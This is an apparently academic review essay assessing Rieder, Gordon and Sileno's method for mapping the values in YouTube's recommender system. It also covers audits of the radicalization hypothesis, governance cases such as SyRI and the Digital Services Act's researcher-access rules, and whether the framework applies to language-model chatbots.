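YouTube's clearest editorial decision came in 2019, when it began to recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so. Its examples included miracle cures and claims that the earth is flat, and such videos could stay on the site. YouTube reported a 70 per cent drop that year in the time Americans spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they did not subscribe to. It calculated this figure itself, using its own definition of "borderline". By March 2021 it had extended the policy to every market where it operates.

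YouTube still intervenes in this way. A June 2026 copy of YouTube's *Recommendations* page lists viewing behaviour, likes, dislikes, subscriptions and satisfaction surveys among the system's signals, along with the reputation and quality of the channel. Outside evaluators help the company judge how an average viewer would see a video. For news, medicine and personal finance, YouTube says it gives prominence to sources it considers high-quality. Early collaborative filtering did not use expert judgement. Rieder and colleagues argue that YouTube has had to bring such judgement back, and the 2026 policy supports their argument.

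American law largely frees online services such as YouTube from liability for what their users post, and leaves them wide discretion over what to remove or promote. Rieder and colleagues place this rule, Section 230, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, but it belongs to the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The 1998 act has a separate safe harbour for copyright, which depends on removing infringing material after a complaint. The mistake does not damage their argument about liability, but a researcher who followed it would look for the rule in the wrong statute and could confuse two quite different sets of duties.

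The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act limits the data that online services may collect about children. YouTube responded with a "made for kids" label that switches off features relying on such data. YouTube says that videos with this label are "more likely" to be recommended alongside other children's videos. Rieder and colleagues conclude that recommendations no longer lead children to the rest of the site, but "more likely" does not support so strong a claim. This is still their best example of outside pressure on YouTube, because the law, the company's response and the announced effect on recommendations are all public.

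### The interface

An interface makes some actions easy and others difficult or impossible, and interface analysis examines which actions it presents as normal. Rieder and colleagues begin by looking for the recommendations. YouTube marks these clearly on its home page, but users can hardly tell how much of the "up next" column or the search results the system has chosen for them personally.

Rieder, Gordon and Sileno then find that users can change almost nothing. Users could not make their subscriptions page the starting page, and they could give feedback on recommendations only through a "not interested" button for single videos. The researchers conclude that YouTube has little or no wish to involve its users in steering the system.

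Rieder and colleagues understate what users can do. A YouTube handout from 2021 or later lists ways to choose topics, remove liked videos and browse privately without affecting recommendations. In 2026 YouTube also tells users that they can pause, edit or delete their search and watch history at any time. Most of these controls work by withholding information. A viewer can delete an evening of quarrelsome videos from her history so that the system doesn't learn from them, but neither document describes a way to ask for more variety or to make her likes count for more than her watch time. The criticism still holds in a narrower form, because YouTube decides how the recommender uses whatever data users let it have.

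### Whose values do the recommendations show?

Researchers can also collect what the running system produces. In a 2018 study of YouTube's search function, Rieder and other colleagues found that results alternated between two patterns. One favoured recent videos, often divisive ones by people who had made their names on YouTube. The other gave more room to traditional media and less polarised views. The study shows that the kind of videos ranked highly can change without any announcement, so results collected at one time may mislead. However, it covers search, where users type in what they want, rather than recommendation, where the system has to infer it.

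Even a perfect record of YouTube's recommendations would not show who is responsible for them, because the same list can have different causes. If extremist videos appear next to a political interview, the reason may be the company's ideology or its inaction. It may also be that people who watched the interview looked for such videos on their own, and the system learned to connect the two.

Rieder and colleagues set this question aside when they treat the recommender itself as the agent. But they also conjecture that YouTube's engineers know broadly how their system behaves, so that there is "intentionality" behind what researchers observe. That inference is hasty, because engineers can know about a result without wanting it. Rieder and colleagues' own reading of the engineering papers also suggests that dividing the system into specialised modules may have left the engineers with less understanding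 of the whole. The 2019 policy is a better basis for attributing intent to the company. Once YouTube had announced that the time Americans spent watching recommended borderline videos had dropped by more than half, it became harder to argue that the company left a similar problem alone because it could not fix it.

### Do the audits support the radicalization hypothesis?

According to the radicalization hypothesis, YouTube leads viewers step by step towards more extreme videos. Rieder and colleagues write that studies of recommended videos have generally found evidence for it, and cite three. One of these, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019), examined 330,925 videos from 349 channels and compared large media channels with three political groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcasters who discussed controversial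 subjects. The "Alt-lite" denied supporting white supremacy but flirted with its ideas, and the "Alt-right" openly embraced them.

The study had two parts, with different results. In the first, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tracked users through more than 72 million comments and found that many moved from the milder channels to the Alt-right. Of the users with light exposure to Alt-right channels in 2018, 23.3 per cent had earlier commented only on Alt-lite channels, and 7.6 per cent only on Intellectual Dark Web channels. The share from the media channels never exceeded 6 per cent. Because a comment can express disagreement, the researchers read 900 of them and found only five that criticised the video.

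For the second part, on the recommender, the researchers collected more than two million video recommendations and about 10,000 channel recommendations, and simulated a user who starts at one channel and follows five recommendations at random. Starting from the Alt-lite, this user came across an Alt-right channel in about 4 per cent of runs when following recommended channels, and in about 0.05 per cent when following recommended videos. The figure for videos is probably too high, because more than three quarters of video recommendations led out of the sample and the simulation ignored them. The data also did not include personalised recommendations. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say they cannot make "bold claims" about the algorithm. They found strong evidence that people became more radical on YouTube, but little evidence that recommended videos led them there.

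Measuring what the recommender contributes requires knowing what people would have watched without following it. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, came closer to this with automated accounts. They used the viewing histories of 125 real users from a large American panel and deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each user, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the user had watched. Of the other three, one always watched the first video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar and one a random video from the home page.

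The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel, then subtracted the score of a bot that followed recommendations from the score of the bot that copied the user. A positive difference means the user's own path was more partisan than the recommender's. The difference was positive for all three rules, small for centrist users and larger for those who watched more far-right videos. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost vanished from the sidebar after about 30 videos, though a few remained on the home page after 90.

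Hosseinmardi and colleagues call this difference the user's "preference", a term that should be treated with caution because the histories come from people who used YouTube with recommendations switched on. Earlier suggestions may have shaped what they later chose. The experiment compares users' own choices with blindly following the recommender, so it cannot show what the same people would have watched on a site that had never recommended anything. It is also limited to desktop viewing, and the bots compressed months of activity into two or three days.

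Other audits have mixed results, but they do not re-establish the original claim. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, used 100,000 "sock puppets", automated accounts that pose as viewers. They found no meaningful rise in ideological extremity as the accounts followed recommendations, but a growing share of the suggestions came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-leaning accounts. This is compatible with the results from the counterfactual bots, because a recommender can offer more and more dubious videos and still offer fewer of them than a committed viewer would pick. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023) reports on an experiment with 360 bots, divided evenly among six political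 groups. The average leftward lean it found is hard to reconcile with a general pull towards the far right, although the average could hide such a pull on a few users.

All these studies measure what people see or watch, but radicalization is a change in what they think. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested opinions directly. In four experiments on two political issues, just under 9,000 people used an imitation of YouTube whose recommendations the researchers controlled. More partisan suggestions had no detectable polarizing effect in the short term. Liu and colleagues cannot rule out effects of long exposure, or effects on a small number of vulnerable people, whom the early warnings were mostly about.

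Rieder and colleagues' statement about the audits was too strong, because it goes further than the 2019 study it cites and contrary evidence already existed by 2021. Hosseinmardi and colleagues describe panel studies, including one of their own from 2021, in which viewing of radical videos did not increase over time on average and closely matched what the same people read elsewhere. These findings weaken the suggestion in Rieder and colleagues' conclusion that optimising for engagement may favour radicalizing videos.

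Recorded recommendations can still show which videos a system offers to which accounts, and comparisons like the one using counterfactual bots can separate some explanations that the records alone cannot. But they cannot provide a lasting description of YouTube, which changed its recommender in 2019. Most of the reassuring results come from the years after that change. They fit YouTube's account of its reforms but do not prove that the earlier fears were unfounded. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot rebuild the site as it was before the change, so what researchers recorded at the time is the only direct evidence of how the old recommender behaved.

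## What the approach changes in AI ethics and governance

Rieder and colleagues also address the people who write rules for AI, often in the form of principles. In 2019, Anna Jobin and colleagues surveyed 84 documents on AI ethics, and an expert group working for the European Commission published guidelines with seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and fairness. Rieder and colleagues call this approach *deontological* because it sets requirements that AI systems ought to satisfy. They consider such documents important, but claim that a wider understanding of normativity is a "necessary precondition" for any prescriptive ethics that "works".

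### What principles leave out

In the three-layer account, engineering habits, sources of revenue, laws and user behaviour already shape what a system does before anyone applies an ethical principle to it. A list of principles does not identify which of these forces matter in a given case, so people who write a new principle may not know what will limit its effect. Suppose a code of conduct requires recommendations to be diverse. YouTube could sincerely endorse the code and change very little, because its ranking stage, as of 2019, scored each video separately to save computing. Somebody who knew about this constraint could ask for a specific change and estimate its cost.

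Rieder and colleagues add that the choice of which topics to discuss is part of the dispute over values. They cite Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum, who argue that treating bias as a technical problem for programmers draws attention away from who gains from AI and who is harmed by it. For example, a company can remove a bias from its hiring software without asking whether it should use such software at all.

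The strength of the claim depends on what "works" means. If it means accounting for the many forces acting on a system, as Rieder and colleagues use the word, the claim is almost a tautology, since nobody can account for forces they don't understand. If it means changing what systems do, the claim is too strong. The American law on children's data changed how YouTube recommends videos without anyone having to map the recommender's values first. A prohibition generally requires less knowledge of a system than an instruction to do something well.

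Even a complete map would not establish which values are right. A researcher may show that a platform gives viewing time more weight than likes, but concluding that the platform should do otherwise requires a further premise about what the platform owes its viewers. The three researchers accept this limit in their companion article for lawyers, where they offer their work as a complement to programmes based on rights and the rule of law, not as an argument against them.

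Rieder, Gordon and Sileno also go beyond description. They end the main article by regretting that YouTube does so little to help people explore its catalogue, and they treat the web designer Steve Krug's slogan "don't make me think" as a social prescription that designers have followed too well. This assumes that people should think more about what they watch, and although many readers will agree, the three layers do not establish it.

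### Law and AI in one assemblage

The companion article, *On mapping values in AI Governance* (2022), starts from the observation that governments use algorithmic systems to regulate people and also try to regulate the systems themselves. Gordon, Rieder and Sileno place law and technology in one *assemblage*, a network of people, machines, rules and practices in which the outcome depends on how the parts work together. Lawyers, by contrast, often picture the law as standing outside the technology and judging it. In an assemblage, a statute may let two agencies share data, for example, but its practical effect depends partly on what their databases record.

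Law is hard to understand because its commands are indeterminate, and a word like "reasonable" acquires its meaning case by case. Software commands are exact, but so many of them interact that people struggle to follow the result. Most researchers try either to make the law less ambiguous or to make the software easier to understand. Neither effort solves the problem when a program has to represent the law, because policy-makers may misunderstand the code, the code may get the law wrong, and no complete statement of the law exists to check it against. *On mapping values in AI Governance* therefore proposes drawing a boundary around each and studying what passes between them.

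Rieder, Gordon and Sileno take their guiding question, what a system works *for*, from Philip Agre. Most AI researchers ask whether a new method works better than the old one, which Agre points out leaves out this prior question. A fraud detector that finds more cases works better for the agency that runs it, but a higher score on a test set doesn't show whether it works for people who depend on benefits.

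Their example is SyRI, which the Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment developed from 2014. It warned municipalities and national agencies, such as the tax authority, of possible welfare fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that it violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence. The judgment centred on the government's failure to explain meaningfully how the technology worked, let alone what its limits were. The court did not settle how to balance privacy against the administration of welfare.

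The court ruled against the legislation that authorised SyRI, not against the software. This supports the idea of an assemblage better than the researchers' own summary does, since the summary refers to "the SyRI technology". The software could not work without rules that let agencies pool their records, and the claimants stopped it by challenging those rules.

Gordon, Rieder and Sileno imagine a lawyer who wants to challenge an algorithmic recommendation, such as a credit rating or a parole decision. She can attack the output alone, or the code and the training. They add a third option, which is to trace the steps at which technical operations turn into normative judgements and back again. They do not work this out for SyRI, but it might lead a lawyer to examine several human decisions. Somebody chose which records to combine, although people had supplied them for other purposes. Somebody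 decided what counted as a sign of fraud, and whether an honest mistake on a form could count as one. An official then had to decide how much suspicion a warning justified, and whether to tell the person concerned. A lawyer could contest any of these decisions even if the software worked as its designers intended.

The SyRI case also counts against the stronger claim about preconditions. The claimants won with a conventional human-rights argument, and the court needed no map of values to hold the government's silence against it. If the government had explained SyRI fully, the court would have had to weigh privacy against fraud control, and the other decisions would have mattered more. Mapping has more to offer someone who objects to a video platform's recommendations, because she usually cannot make the company justify itself in this way.

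### Responsibility and the flow of data

Computer scientists have tried harder to build fairness into software than any other principle. In *Like Circles in the Water* (2021), Sileno, Boer and colleagues, including Rieder and Gordon, list four common methods. Engineers can remove sensitive details from the input, correct the training data, adjust the model's parameters, or add a module that corrects the output. All four deal with data inside the system or close to it. Sileno and colleagues propose to treat fairness as a matter of *data flows*, meaning who passes information to whom and what the recipient does with it.

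Information that is harmless in one flow can be harmful in another. Using ethnicity to set an insurance premium is discriminatory, but using it to suggest the colour of a dress need not be. The effects also extend beyond the person the information describes. When a recruiter relies on a model's score, the decision affects the applicant, the competing applicants and their families, and perhaps the people whose data trained the model.

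Context matters even for measuring discrimination. Sileno and colleagues discuss *conditional demographic disparity*, a test that Sandra Wachter and colleagues recommend. The test divides people into groups by a condition that might explain the outcome, such as working hours. There is a preliminary case for discrimination if, in any group, protected people make up a smaller share of those who got the good outcome than of those who got the bad one.

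An invented example shows why the choice of R matters. A company has two departments, each with 100 applicants. The first hires half of its applicants and the second a tenth, and both treat men and women alike:

| | Women hired | Men hired | Women rejected | Men rejected | A | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department 1 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 20% | 20% |
| Department 2 | 8 | 2 | 72 | 18 | 80% | 80% |
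| Whole company | 18 | 42 | 82 | 58 | 30% | 59% |

The test indicates discrimination in the company as a whole but not within the departments. The division by department fairly explains the company-wide result if women applied to the second department because they preferred the work, but it hides discrimination if targeted job advertisements steered them there. The numbers are not enough to determine which explanation is right, because that depends on what happened before anyone applied.

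Sileno and colleagues decide who is responsible for an outcome by asking whether an agent can control its own behaviour, foresee the results, and evaluate them by some set of preferences or values. No agent has these abilities completely, and the test applies to software and organisations as well as to people. YouTube's recommender can partly foresee results, since it predicts clicks and likes, but engineers decide how much each prediction counts. Under this test, responsibility therefore traces back to the engineers and their managers, which helps with a question that the main article left open when it treated the recommender itself as the agent.

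The paper also recommends giving software some autonomy to judge whether a requested operation is justified. It doesn't describe a working system, and someone would have to check the software's judgements. Sileno (2024) partly addresses the need for checking in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*. He argues that because any such system can go wrong, people must be able to appeal its decisions, and courts or other competent bodies must be able to overrule them. He wants engineers to design for this from the start.

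### Platform observability

An appeal is of little use to someone who cannot find out what happened. The usual remedy is transparency, but Rieder and Hofmann (2020) consider it inadequate on its own in *Towards platform observability*. Transparency rules rest on the assumption that disclosure produces insight and that insight produces control. But somebody selects what to disclose, and organisations can respond with superficial changes. A disclosure also describes a platform at a single moment, while the platform keeps changing as its users and engineers react to one another.

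Rieder and Hofmann propose *observability* instead, meaning the conditions under which outsiders can follow a platform's behaviour over time. Their first principle is to look beyond single algorithms to a platform's effects on society, and to judge those effects by the public interest. The second is to observe continuously, and the third is to build the skills and institutions that observers need, possibly including a European Platform Observatory.

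Rieder, Gordon and Sileno use the German petrol market as one of their models. Filling stations must report their prices in real time to a unit of the Federal Cartel Office, which passes them on to websites and apps, so nobody has to inspect stations or rely on their owners' cooperation. Researchers studying platforms had no comparable right to data in 2020. When a New York University team used a browser plug-in to study how Facebook targeted advertisements, Facebook sent them a cease-and-desist letter. YouTube let researchers download lists of related videos, but these left out the personalised recommendations.

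### What researchers can obtain in 2026

The European Union has since given researchers a legal route to such data. *Outside the Black Box* applies the idea of observability to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and describes how new rules on access complement the familiar duties to explain algorithms. Under Article 40 of the act, which covers services with more than 45 million users in the EU, researchers request public data from the company but need a regulator's approval for non-public data. Even those who want only public data must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data (European Commission, 2025). The detailed rules for non-public data date from July 2025.

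National regulators had received 49 applications for non-public data by 19 May 2026, mostly concerning social media, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) reports from a lecture by the social scientist Katrin Weller that regulators had approved none by mid-September. Companies must also publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called these superficial. Access to public data is also difficult because platforms disagree about what is public, although the Commission has opened several proceedings to enforce the duty to provide it and has fined X.

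In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), one team of researchers describes how its request for TikTok data was rejected. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and two of its members had already taken part in a pilot project on such requests. In February the Irish regulator, which is responsible for TikTok, told the researchers that they had failed five of seven criteria. For instance, they had not sufficiently proved their status as researchers or their independence from commercial interests. The immediate obstacle was therefore a public authority's paperwork requirements, not the company's secrecy.

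These rules could eventually change the method of Rieder, Gordon and Sileno substantially. Researchers have asked for the results of experiments in which platforms test new features on users. These could show which alternatives a company considered and which result persuaded it. Researchers who use encircling can currently only guess at both. But the law allows access only for research on "systemic risks", such as illegal content or harm to elections. A scholar who wanted to know how much YouTube values a like compared with a minute of viewing would have to connect her question to one of these risks.

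The Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to publish risk assessments and audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe a searchable library of these documents, which they find lengthy, legalistic and often hard to understand. For a study of values, the documents are a new kind of company statement, written for a regulator. Researchers should read them with the same caution as YouTube's engineering papers, since each company assesses its own risks. So far the act has weakened the premise of secrecy mainly through these documents, and hardly at all through access to internal data.

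### Values that everyone endorses

Better access would not settle what the public interest requires. Rieder and Hofmann admit that the concept is vague, but see this as an advantage because it can cover very different platforms. Vagueness also seems to benefit companies. In *Value-driven AI Governance* (2026), Rebecca Scharlach and colleagues compared the EU's AI Act with the policies of five AI companies. Both mostly invoked the same values: accuracy, authenticity, control, improvement, privacy, safety and security. Privacy, safety and security usually had the same meaning in both, but "improvement" did not. The documents also shifted responsibility for upholding values from one party to another. Scharlach and colleagues conclude that companies use words with several meanings to claim that they serve the public interest while avoiding substantial accountability.

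David Moats and colleagues warn of a similar danger in *The dark side of public values in algorithmic systems* (2026). They find public values slippery and are wary of appeals to them that never specify what those values require. Scharlach replies in a commentary, *Finding the value of values*, that many other kinds of value terms are just as slippery.

This supports Rieder, Gordon and Sileno better than their argument about preconditions does. If a regulator and a company both promise "improvement", the promise means little until somebody finds out what the company measures. A critic of YouTube can compare the signals behind "satisfaction" with what viewers say they want. But the findings also apply to "public interest". Anyone who judges platforms by that standard has to say what it requires in a given case, and people with different politics will disagree about that.

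### Do the layers fit language models?

Rieder, Gordon and Sileno designed their three layers with recommenders in mind and did not test them on the language models behind today's chatbots. They did not make the comparison that follows.

The concept of ambient technical knowledge applies easily to language models. Engineers at different companies read the same papers, and many train their models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Researchers can therefore apply the article's questions about a "good recommendation" to a "good answer". They can ask who the judges were, what instructions they had, and whether they preferred some answers because they were correct or because they were flattering. Experiments are in one respect easier than with recommenders, because some companies publish complete trained models that researchers can run and alter.

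On local design conditions, some makers of language models say more about their values than YouTube does. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI arranged it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, within limits that OpenAI sets, and the model should normally treat a user's instructions as the best evidence of what she values. A recommender that learns from clicks and viewing times instead infers what people want from what they do.

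OpenAI also dropped much of the Model Spec's detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgement for cases that no instruction covers. That may be sensible, but it makes the document harder to use as evidence. An outsider can check whether a model follows a specific rule, but two people may disagree about whether an answer shows "care". Like any statement of intent, the Model Spec also cannot show how the models actually behave.

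*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) is a large study of materialized values by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The researchers took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept about 308,000 that called for more than factual answers. Using a language model, they identified 3,307 values that Claude stated or demonstrated. Some, such as transparency, appeared in many contexts. Others depended on the subject. For example, Claude stressed "healthy boundaries" in advice on relationships and "historical accuracy" in answers about controversial events. Claude strongly supported the user's own values in 28.2 per cent of the conversations and strongly resisted them in 3 per cent.

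The dependence on context fits the view that some values emerge in use. It also raises the question of whose values they are, as Johnson and Verdicchio's objection does for any system. If someone asks for help with a formal letter and the analysis records "professionalism", the value may come from the user's request, from Claude's training, or from how the labelling model classifies the answer. The study also covers only half of what Rieder, Gordon and Sileno mean by value(s), because labels on single conversations cannot show whether a certain manner of answering keeps customers paying.

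Outsiders could not have done this study, because Anthropic holds the conversations. They can send a model their own prompts, much as auditors of YouTube use automated accounts, but this shows how the model answers researchers rather than what happens in ordinary use. European law now offers limited access to data from ChatGPT, which on 31 August 2026 became the first chatbot under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act. OpenAI had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, and the duties, including data access, apply to its search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*), whose 159.1 million users are only some of the people who use ChatGPT. A researcher who wanted to repeat Anthropic's study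 on ChatGPT would therefore have a legal route only to data from the search function, and only if she could link her question to a systemic risk.
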